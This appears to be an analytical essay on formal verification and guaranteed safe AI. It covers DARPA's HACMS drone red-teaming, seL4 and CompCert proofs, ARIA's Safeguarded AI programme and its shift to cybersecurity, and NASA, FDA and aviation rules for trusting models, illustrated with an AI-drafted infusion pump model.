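DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, set out to show that formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. A red team first attacked the vehicles as they were. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the team connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. According to DARPA's case study *HACMS*, the red team also soon reached the flight-control computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that the company's engineers had been confident nobody could hack.

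Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and proved three properties of the new system:

- Its programs never read or write memory they shouldn't, which rules out many common attacks.
- It discards any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorised sender.
- Any valid message that reaches it will eventually take effect at the motors.

The third property doesn't guarantee that messages arrive, because an enemy can jam the radio.

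The model behind these proofs described the quadcopter's programs and the connections between them. The researchers used assume-guarantee contracts to combine the proofs for separate parts. They assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers knew the whole design, including the source code, but couldn't touch the aircraft.

Nondeterminism suits this problem well because nobody can put a probability on what an attacker will send. The model has to allow any message, but this adds little difficulty because software can simply discard a bad one. The water tank, by contrast, needed a drain to handle water that ran back from a customer's roof.

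The red team tested the vehicles again after each phase.

| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work began | Six weeks, all documents and source code | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | The same | They couldn't break in |
| Phase 2, quadcopter and helicopter | Also full control of the Linux software on board | They wrecked the camera application but couldn't disrupt the flight |
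| Phase 3, helicopter | Malware from a disloyal mechanic or a tampered camera | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted zone |

DARPA was confident enough to repeat the second attack while Little Bird was flying with two test pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how it handled.

The second phase is a precedent for the gatekeeper plan because a small verified component protected the aircraft from a large untrusted one. But it did this by keeping the camera software away from the flight controls, so nobody had to predict how the software's output would affect the helicopter. An AI that flies the helicopter needs access to those controls, and to give it that access safely, engineers would need a model of how the aircraft responds to each command.

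### The seL4 kernel and the price of a proof

The seL4 microkernel confined the camera software. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has complete control of the computer and sets which programs may use which parts of it. A fault in it may let an attacker get from one program into all the others.

seL4's designers proved that its code behaves exactly as its specification requires. They also proved that it enforces the rules on which program may access what, and that an engineer can configure it so that information doesn't leak between partitions. A further proof covers the translation of the code into machine instructions, so users don't have to trust the compiler, the program that does the translating. The configuration matters, because the kernel can only enforce the boundaries that somebody has set.

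Fisher and colleagues compare the effort that went into several verified programs.

| Program | Code and proof | Effort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years | About 10% slower than an unverified kernel at passing messages |
| CompCert, a compiler | 42,000 lines in all | 3 person-years | 7% to 12% slower code than a standard compiler with optimisation on |
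| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark, a web browser | 5,500 lines in all | Half a person-year | 24% slower |

Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. The team spent another nine improving its tools. At 13 person-years per 10,000 lines, a million lines would take 1,300 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide.

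Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 was so much harder to verify than CompCert. First, a kernel's correct behaviour takes longer to describe than a compiler's, since a compiler only has to produce a program that does what the original does. Second, a compiler works in separate stages that can be verified separately, whereas the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another. A hospital resembles a kernel in both respects, since people disagree about what it should achieve and a shortage of beds in one ward soon affects the others.

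These projects also showed the value of writing code and its proof together. Programmers can then choose a design that makes the proof easier, but someone modelling a river or a patient can't change it to simplify the proof. Accurate models are difficult to build even for computer systems. Fisher and colleagues list models of processors and operating-system interfaces among the unsolved problems, and describe building them as labour-intensive.

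### Errors outside the proof

CompCert has been tested unusually thoroughly. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, and his colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random programs to find bugs in compilers. Csmith found 325 bugs across various compilers. The ones in CompCert were in a part that its author hadn't verified and in its model of the hardware. Csmith spent about six years of processor time testing the verified part and found no cases of wrong code.

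That is strong evidence for the method, since every other compiler had bugs in the corresponding part. It also shows where to look for errors in a verified system. A correct proof rules out errors in the part it covers, so any that remain are in the proof's assumptions or in the specification.

According to *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), Draper Laboratory's final report as the HACMS red team, vulnerabilities remained in the vehicles at the end of the programme, despite an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack. DARPA writes that nobody has yet hacked "the system", apparently meaning Little Bird. The two accounts may be compatible, because Draper's summary doesn't identify the vehicles or give the details of each attack.

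Some of the remaining problems involved communications, much of which the programme had placed outside its scope. Others arose when non-experts misunderstood what a tool had verified and thought they were better protected than they were. The problems that matter most for world models were in the specifications. An aircraft left its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside. A ground vehicle could be made to crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly.

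The braking failure is a small field test of a physical model. If the model's figure for braking capacity is too high, the vehicle starts to slow down too late, as in the example of the car heading for a wall. This can happen even when the software has no bugs and the proof is valid. To exploit the error, an attacker only has to create a situation in which the vehicle relies on its brakes.

The incorrect braking figure is an error in the world model because it describes the vehicle rather than what anyone wants from it, although Draper Laboratory lists it under weak specifications. Braking is also one of the easiest physical facts to check, since engineers can measure it with a tape measure and an empty road. HACMS was mainly about errors in code, and its researchers may have given less attention to physics. Still, if a well-funded team can get the brakes wrong, a model with thousands of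 physical assumptions will need far more systematic checking than a good software team would do by habit.

Dickson's example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, shows the same limit. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a tool called PropCheck to explore every state of a design for the computer system that guided the landing, but the verified software couldn't guarantee that the rover would land safely.

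About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If every failure has a single cause, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. That reduction is worthwhile on a mission that costs billions, but most of the risk would remain. To prove that the rover would land safely, the engineers would have needed a sound model of the Martian atmosphere and the spacecraft's mechanical parts.

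### ARIA's original test

ARIA set out to extend this kind of proof to the physical systems themselves. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. As Ammann explains in the revised thesis, the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

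The programme had three main parts. The first was mathematical theory and software tools. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which were meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI would write world models. The second was an £18 million machine-learning effort to train AI to use those languages. The third was applications, for which ARIA invited proposals in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

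Nine British teams, two of them led from Oxford, received funding for the first phase of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A second phase would then have deployed AI in real physical systems.

### Eighty interviews about medicines

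The application that ARIA describes most fully is SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, lead the project. Their team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library of supply-chain processes and their mathematical models.

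A library is a sensible product because many companies store, inspect and ship medicines in similar ways. A modeller could start from a standard cold-storage process and adjust it for a particular warehouse. The risk, as with the AI models that copied textbook algorithms, is that the standard process differs from the real one. A warehouse may follow the standard process in normal operation but depart from it when a freezer fails.

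According to ARIA's programme page, the team "identified and validated the most promising applications". Validating applications presumably means finding out which uses of the technology companies would want. Validating the models is a separate task, and the page gives no measure of how well they match a real supply chain. Testing them on shipping records that weren't used to build them, preferably from a shortage or a recall, could provide one.

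Even 80 interviews can miss rare events. If one in a hundred people in the industry has seen a particular dangerous failure, there is a 45% chance that none of 80 randomly chosen interviewees has seen it. An interviewer can improve the odds by seeking out people who have dealt with accidents or by asking everyone about the worst day they can remember.

In May 2026, HASH's pilot projects were under way and it was looking for partners in other industries. It said it hoped its platform would eventually provide probabilistic proofs of safety.

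### ARIA changes course

ARIA had planned to give the £18 million for machine learning to a single non-profit organisation, but it never made the award. It had paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals, and then opened the competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gave his reasons in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now expected general models to acquire many of the skills the programme needed without special effort, which made a dedicated team seem much less valuable. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. When he told a colleague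 this, the colleague asked why they didn't stop at once, and ARIA's chief executive soon agreed.

The £18 million went to the tools instead. This was a reasonable bet on what AI would be able to do with software. AI models had trouble writing syntactically valid TLA+ in 2025 but little trouble by 2026, although no one had trained them for ARIA's purposes. It is less clear whether they will improve in the same way at writing models of physical systems. AI companies can train on proofs and programs because a computer can check the results, and they have no comparable way to check a model of a chemical plant.

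ARIA later cancelled the second phase of physical applications too, and redirected the applications work towards cybersecurity. It explained that the demonstrations were supposed to offer a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This depended partly on the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which ARIA says events had proved false. If a model is openly available, anyone can download it and run it without a gatekeeper.

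Around the same time, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. This has a practical advantage over the original aim, because a water company can install secure software whatever AI developers or foreign governments do.

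### Eight cybersecurity projects

ARIA's present plan is much like HACMS. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA wants "blue teams" to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. A central red team will attack each system. The main difference from HACMS is that AI is supposed to do much of the proving, so that teams can attempt proofs that would otherwise take too long.

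The work runs in eight-week sprints. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay written from within ARIA, explains that this lets teams keep adjusting their ambitions as AI improves. The essay also asks whether these methods are ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs.

ARIA has awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme page gives no results from them yet. Applications closed only on 1 July 2026, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call, so the lack of results is expected. A further round closes on 31 October.

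The effort that went into seL4 gives a rough standard for judging the results. The average award is £2.75 million, which pays for about 18 person-years if each costs £150,000. seL4's code and proof took 13 person-years, and today's teams can reuse many of the tools that its designers had to improve. Verifying another 10,000 lines would therefore show very little about AI. A proof would be convincing if it covered a much larger program, or if a few people finished it in months and could quickly repair it whenever the code changed.

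In his interview, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control have moved connections from dedicated wires to the internet, where attackers can reach them. The firewall would protect each of these connections.

Such a firewall could make a physical system much safer without a model of its physics. For the water tank, it could guarantee that only the authorised controller's commands reach the pump. But if that controller is an AI that decides to shut off the inflow when the tank holds 11 litres, the firewall will let the command through. Blocking such unsafe commands requires a model of the tank.

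### What the change of course is evidence of

ARIA hasn't said that it cancelled the second phase because modelling the physical world is too hard, though the decision could be read that way. It cancelled the phase while the first projects were still running, which suggests it wasn't responding to their failure. It let those projects continue to their planned end and considered extra funding for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. Ammann's thesis still lists energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices among the later applications.

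However, the thesis says that the programme will move on to those systems as its tools and capabilities mature, which implies that these aren't mature enough yet. It still values such applications at hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so if ARIA had believed it could deliver them soon, it would have had a good reason to carry on even after giving up on an international agreement. ARIA probably considers physical modelling slower and less certain than software, though not hopeless.

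Dalrymple openly gives speed as a reason. He expects AI to change society sooner than he once did, so the programme needs to have an effect sooner, and in information technology it is much quicker to find out whether something works. A proof checker can reject a bad proof in seconds, and a red team can attack a finished program the same week. Testing a model of a medicine supply chain might mean waiting for the next shortage.

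He also hopes that AI companies will train their models on ARIA's open-source tools, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. If they do, AI will get better at work that a proof checker can verify. The tools for proving things about a world model could then improve much faster than anyone's ability to tell whether the world model is accurate.

The third reading, that priorities changed, fits ARIA's own account best. AI had become better at attacking computers, dangerous models had become openly available, and governments seemed unlikely to agree on gatekeepers in time. These would have been reasons to turn to cybersecurity even if physical modelling had been going well. But funding bodies rarely announce that an idea has disappointed them, so ARIA's account does not rule out disappointment with physical modelling.

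The pivot is therefore weak evidence about whether people and AI can build accurate models of physical systems, and its larger effect is to postpone the experiment that would have provided strong evidence. Ammann leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, but the programme ends that December, so new teams would have less than a year to model a physical system and prove something about it. Until then, the best evidence from the programme would be detailed results from the nine first-phase teams, especially any comparison of their models with events the modellers hadn't seen.

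## What regulators and other outsiders need before they rely on a model

Comparing a model with events its authors hadn't seen matters most to people who didn't help build it. A hospital that buys an AI-controlled pump can't repeat the modellers' interviews or read every draft. Regulators faced this problem long before AI could write models, because engineers have been using simulations for decades to argue for their designs.

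### How NASA grades a model

NASA wrote its rules for models in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current edition, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. In a handbook on applying them, NASA (2026) explains that it depends on models more than most industries do because a spacecraft is often the only one of its kind. Airlines can gain confidence from many hours of test flights.

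How strictly a project should follow the standard depends on how much the model influences a decision and on the consequences if that decision is wrong. The model's influence is lowest when engineers have ample data from the real system, and highest when the model is their only evidence. NASA suggests the following scheme, which projects may adjust.

| Influence of the model | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
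|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling (only evidence) | Optional | Managers decide | In full | In full | In full |
| Significant | Optional | Managers decide | Managers decide | In full | In full |
| Moderate | Optional | Managers decide | Managers decide | Managers decide | In full |
| Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Managers decide | Managers decide |
| Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Managers decide |

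Guaranteed safe AI tends to fall in the top right corner. Its advocates want proofs because tests can't show that a failure rate is very low, so the model may be the main or only evidence for the rate they claim.

NASA also grades the evidence for a model from 0 to 4 on several factors. For validation, level 1 means the concept behind the model compares well with the available information. Level 2 requires a match with data from a similar system, and level 3 with data from the real system in representative conditions. Level 4 requires every output to match the real system over its full range, in its real operating environment.

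A model with controlling influence can't reach level 4, because "controlling" means nobody has data from the real system in its real environment. The water tank has a milder version of this problem, because its records include no data on a nearly empty tank.

NASA advises against combining the grades, so flawless code can't make up for weak validation. The project chooses the grades it needs, and a Technical Authority, who acts as a check on the project's managers, approves them.

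The project must also keep records that could expose some of the mistakes AI systems make. Since 2024 these have had to include the units of every quantity, which should help a reader spot a mix-up between litres an hour and litres a minute. The project must record each assumption with its reason and likely effect, and describe the changes to the real system that would make the model obsolete. NASA doesn't require a technical review, but the project must record any that takes place. A model can reach either of the top two grades for review only if independent experts have examined it.

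### Models of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which covers models based on physics, biological mechanisms or other first principles. The FDA based the draft version's nine-step procedure heavily on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, according to Mezher's *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022). V&V 40 adapts several of NASA's concepts.

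The FDA wants evidence that a model is credible for a stated "context of use", meaning the model's role in answering a particular question. A model of blood flow might be good enough to choose between two valve designs but not to predict how long either will last. According to Lenz's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2022), the agency complained that companies often gave no clear reason for trusting a model in its context of use.

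In a separate draft on AI models for drugs, the FDA defined model risk as a combination of influence and consequence. The law firm Troutman (2025) explains that influence means the amount of evidence from the model relative to other evidence, and that higher risk calls for more oversight. A company therefore has less to prove about its model if it relies on it less. If patient trials already support a dose limit, a simulation that agrees with them needs less scrutiny than one that replaces them.

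### What aviation gives a proof credit for

Aviation authorities judge aircraft software against a standard called DO-178C. Under the previous version, a manufacturer could use formal proof only as an "alternative method" that it had to justify. Airbus earned certification credit this way for the A380, but apparently had some trouble persuading the authorities, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011).

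The DO-333 supplement removed the need for that special justification, as *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* explains. A manufacturer can now count a proof towards the checks it must make on its software's requirements, design and source code. FAS's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) describes how to do the same for the compiled program, which is what the aircraft runs.

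The manufacturer must also show that its tools can be trusted, since a faulty verifier might report a proof where none exists. This is called tool qualification, and the standard for it is DO-330. A two-year project for NASA, described in *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, looked for theoretical weaknesses in three categories of formal tools and rehearsed the qualification of two tool sets. NASA's *DO-330 case studies* include a rehearsal for the model checker Kind 2.

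The NASA project also studied chains of tools, which matter when AI writes the model. One program may translate the AI's draft into the verifier's language and another may simplify it, and either could drop an assumption. A small proof checker is easier to qualify than the rest of the chain, but it can't check whether the translator produced the right model.

DO-333 covers an aircraft's software, while NASA's and the FDA's rules concern how well a model matches the physical world. A developer of guaranteed safe AI would need to satisfy both kinds of rule. For example, Draper Laboratory found a wrong braking figure in a ground vehicle. Under a rule like DO-333, a proof that the braking software met its requirements would have earned credit despite that error.

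### An AI-drafted model of an infusion pump

Suppose a hospital pump delivers a painkiller after surgery, and an AI system adjusts the rate, *u*, between 0 and 4 milligrams an hour. A language model has read the pump's manual and some pharmacology papers, and drafted a model in which *x* is the amount of drug in the patient's body:

d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *kx*.

Here *k* is the fraction of the drug that the body clears per hour. The draft assumes that *k* is at least 0.2, and the specification requires *x* never to exceed 20 milligrams. At 20 milligrams, the body clears at least 4 milligrams an hour. The pump can't supply the drug faster than that, so *x* can't rise further. A patient who starts with none of the drug therefore stays within the limit whatever rates the AI chooses.

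The figures are invented, but the proof is correct and any checker would accept it. If a patient with failing kidneys clears only a tenth of the drug per hour and the pump runs at full rate, the amount in the body will pass 20 milligrams in about seven hours and eventually approach 40.

A wrong decision could kill someone, so the harm counts as catastrophic under NASA's scheme, and the standard is mandatory however much other evidence there is. The manufacturer's file might look like this.

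| Claim | Evidence it could have | Likely gap | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump delivers the requested rate | Bench tests, including a blocked tube | Pumps after years of use | Test engineer |
| Patients clear at least a fifth of the drug per hour | Published studies | Patients with failing kidneys | Clinical pharmacologist |
| No other source of the drug matters | Interviews and incident reports | Doses that another ward gave earlier | Senior nurse |
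| The proof is correct | A certificate and a checker | Qualification of the translator and checker | Software engineer |
| 20 milligrams is the right limit | Clinical guidelines | Patients' views on pain and risk | Medical director |

The AI's authorship matters most for the clearance rate. The AI may have copied the value, 0.2, from a study of healthy adults, much as the draft of Etcd reproduced a published algorithm. The pharmacologist needs to know which paper the figure came from and who took part in the study. NASA calls this information the data's pedigree. In *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, NASA also expects projects to keep versions of the AI models, prompts and data they use, which would let an investigator retrace the mistake.

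NASA assigns each requirement to an accountable person or group, called the "responsible party". An AI agent can't take that role in any useful sense, because nobody can discipline it or ask it in court why it chose the value 0.2. Having to sign gives the pharmacologist a reason to ask for the kidney data first, although a signature doesn't in itself make a reviewer more accurate.

The authorities' position on AI-written formal models is less clear. NASA wants engineers to treat AI-generated models much like any others, while considering the added risks. Its advice is mostly about neural networks trained to imitate a system, for example that engineers need enough data to fit every parameter, and its handbook doesn't cover generative AI tools. When AI automates part of the modelling, NASA asks engineers to assess the effect on credibility, which in principle would cover the AI's draft of the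 pump equation. Its software guidance also recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case. This recommendation clearly applies to the AI that controls the pump, but it is less clear whether it applies to the AI that only drafted the equation.

The FDA's 2023 guidance doesn't apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. The pump's equation is mechanistic whether a person or an AI wrote it, so on a plain reading it falls within the guidance. I think this distinction is right, as long as the manufacturer discloses the AI's role, because a pharmacologist can dispute *k* ≥ 0.2 without knowing anything about language models.

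### Tying a certificate to a machine

Even a complete file describes the pump's design, not the particular pump in the hospital. Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof. Its circuits may have manufacturing defects, or someone may have added a backdoor.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that cryptography can link a certificate to a particular system and show that nobody has altered the system since. One way is to use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The certificate would list the fingerprints of the controller, the model and the specification. When the pump starts, a secure chip would compute the controller's fingerprint and sign the result, and the hospital's computer would compare that fingerprint with the one on the certificate.

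Ammann accepts that people would also have to trust the hardware, since a chip that has been tampered with could report the right fingerprint while running something else. She points to research on tamper-resistant hardware, including flexHEG, a proposal for building such checks into the hardware that runs AI.

Checking fingerprints is a good answer for software, and it would stop a hospital from unknowingly running an unverified version, but it doesn't cover the rest of the machine. If a nurse loads a syringe with twice the expected concentration, every fingerprint still matches, but the pump can deliver 8 milligrams an hour and the patient's level can approach 40. Dickson's question has to include the syringe, so the hospital still needs barcodes, inspections and regular tests.

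Updates cause a different problem, because any change to the controller changes its fingerprint and the old certificate no longer applies, even if the programmer only corrected a spelling mistake on the screen. Assume-guarantee contracts can limit the extra work. If the screen and the dosing program have separate certificates, the manufacturer only has to check that the new screen still meets its own guarantee. A newly trained neural network would need a new proof, which could take longer than the training.

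Other changes can make a model wrong without altering any file. If the hospital starts using the pump for children, the fingerprints will still match, but the assumption about clearance may be false. NASA's requirement to state in advance the conditions that would make a model obsolete helps here, but only if whoever decides to use the pump for children knows about those conditions.

Sometimes an outsider needs to check a certificate without seeing all the information it is based on. A manufacturer may want to keep its controller secret, and two rival AI companies may want proof that neither has exceeded an agreed amount of computing power. Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The manufacturer would publish the controller's fingerprint, run the checker privately, and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the checker had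 accepted a certificate for the program with that fingerprint.

She argues that this would build trust more easily than red-teaming, which may require companies to share commercially sensitive data. It works well for hiding the controller, but the world model and specification should stay public. If the model were hidden, a regulator could confirm that some valid proof exists but couldn't object that *k* is too high for patients with failing kidneys.

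### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Pharmacology cannot determine that the pump's limit should be 20 milligrams, because a lower limit leaves more patients in pain and a higher one exposes more of them to an overdose. Once the number is in a formula, it can look like a technical fact, and a proof that the pump stays within it may discourage people from asking who chose it.

NASA's own scheme contains choices of this kind. Its examples of catastrophic consequences include both a person's death and cost overruns that cancel a programme. That may suit a space agency deciding how carefully to check its models, but a patient might object if a hospital put the two in the same category.

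ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has funded six teams to work on the link between its technology and society. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads a project on combining people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on writing specifications through public deliberation. Other teams work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations and privacy-preserving verification.

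Combining preferences is harder than counting votes. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a low limit, a high limit, and a high limit with hourly checks by a nurse. Three equally large groups rank the options differently:

- Patients prefer the high limit with checks, then the low limit, then the high limit alone.
- Nurses prefer the low limit, then the high limit alone, then the high limit with checks.
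- Managers prefer the high limit alone, then the high limit with checks, then the low limit.

Two of the three groups prefer the high limit with checks to the low limit. Two prefer the low limit to the high limit alone, and two prefer the high limit alone to the high limit with checks. Each option therefore loses to another. If the hospital votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can choose the result. The formal specification would contain only the winning rule.

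An average can also hide a high risk to a small group. Suppose the specification limits the chance of an overdose to one in a million per patient per day, averaged over all patients. If only the 1% of patients with failing kidneys are at risk, each of them could face a daily risk of one in 10,000 while the pump still met the specification. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, but someone has to decide which groups need their own limit.

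Ammann answers worries about specifications by saying that theirs are at least explicit, so many different people can examine them and object. With an AI trained to follow a written list of principles, it is much less clear how the principles affect what the AI does. I agree that this is an advantage, but most patients can't tell from a probability bound that it leaves them with a hundred times the average risk. For each limit it considered, the manufacturer could publish the expected number of overdoses and of patients left in pain in each group. People could then argue about the limit before anyone proves that the pump obeys it.
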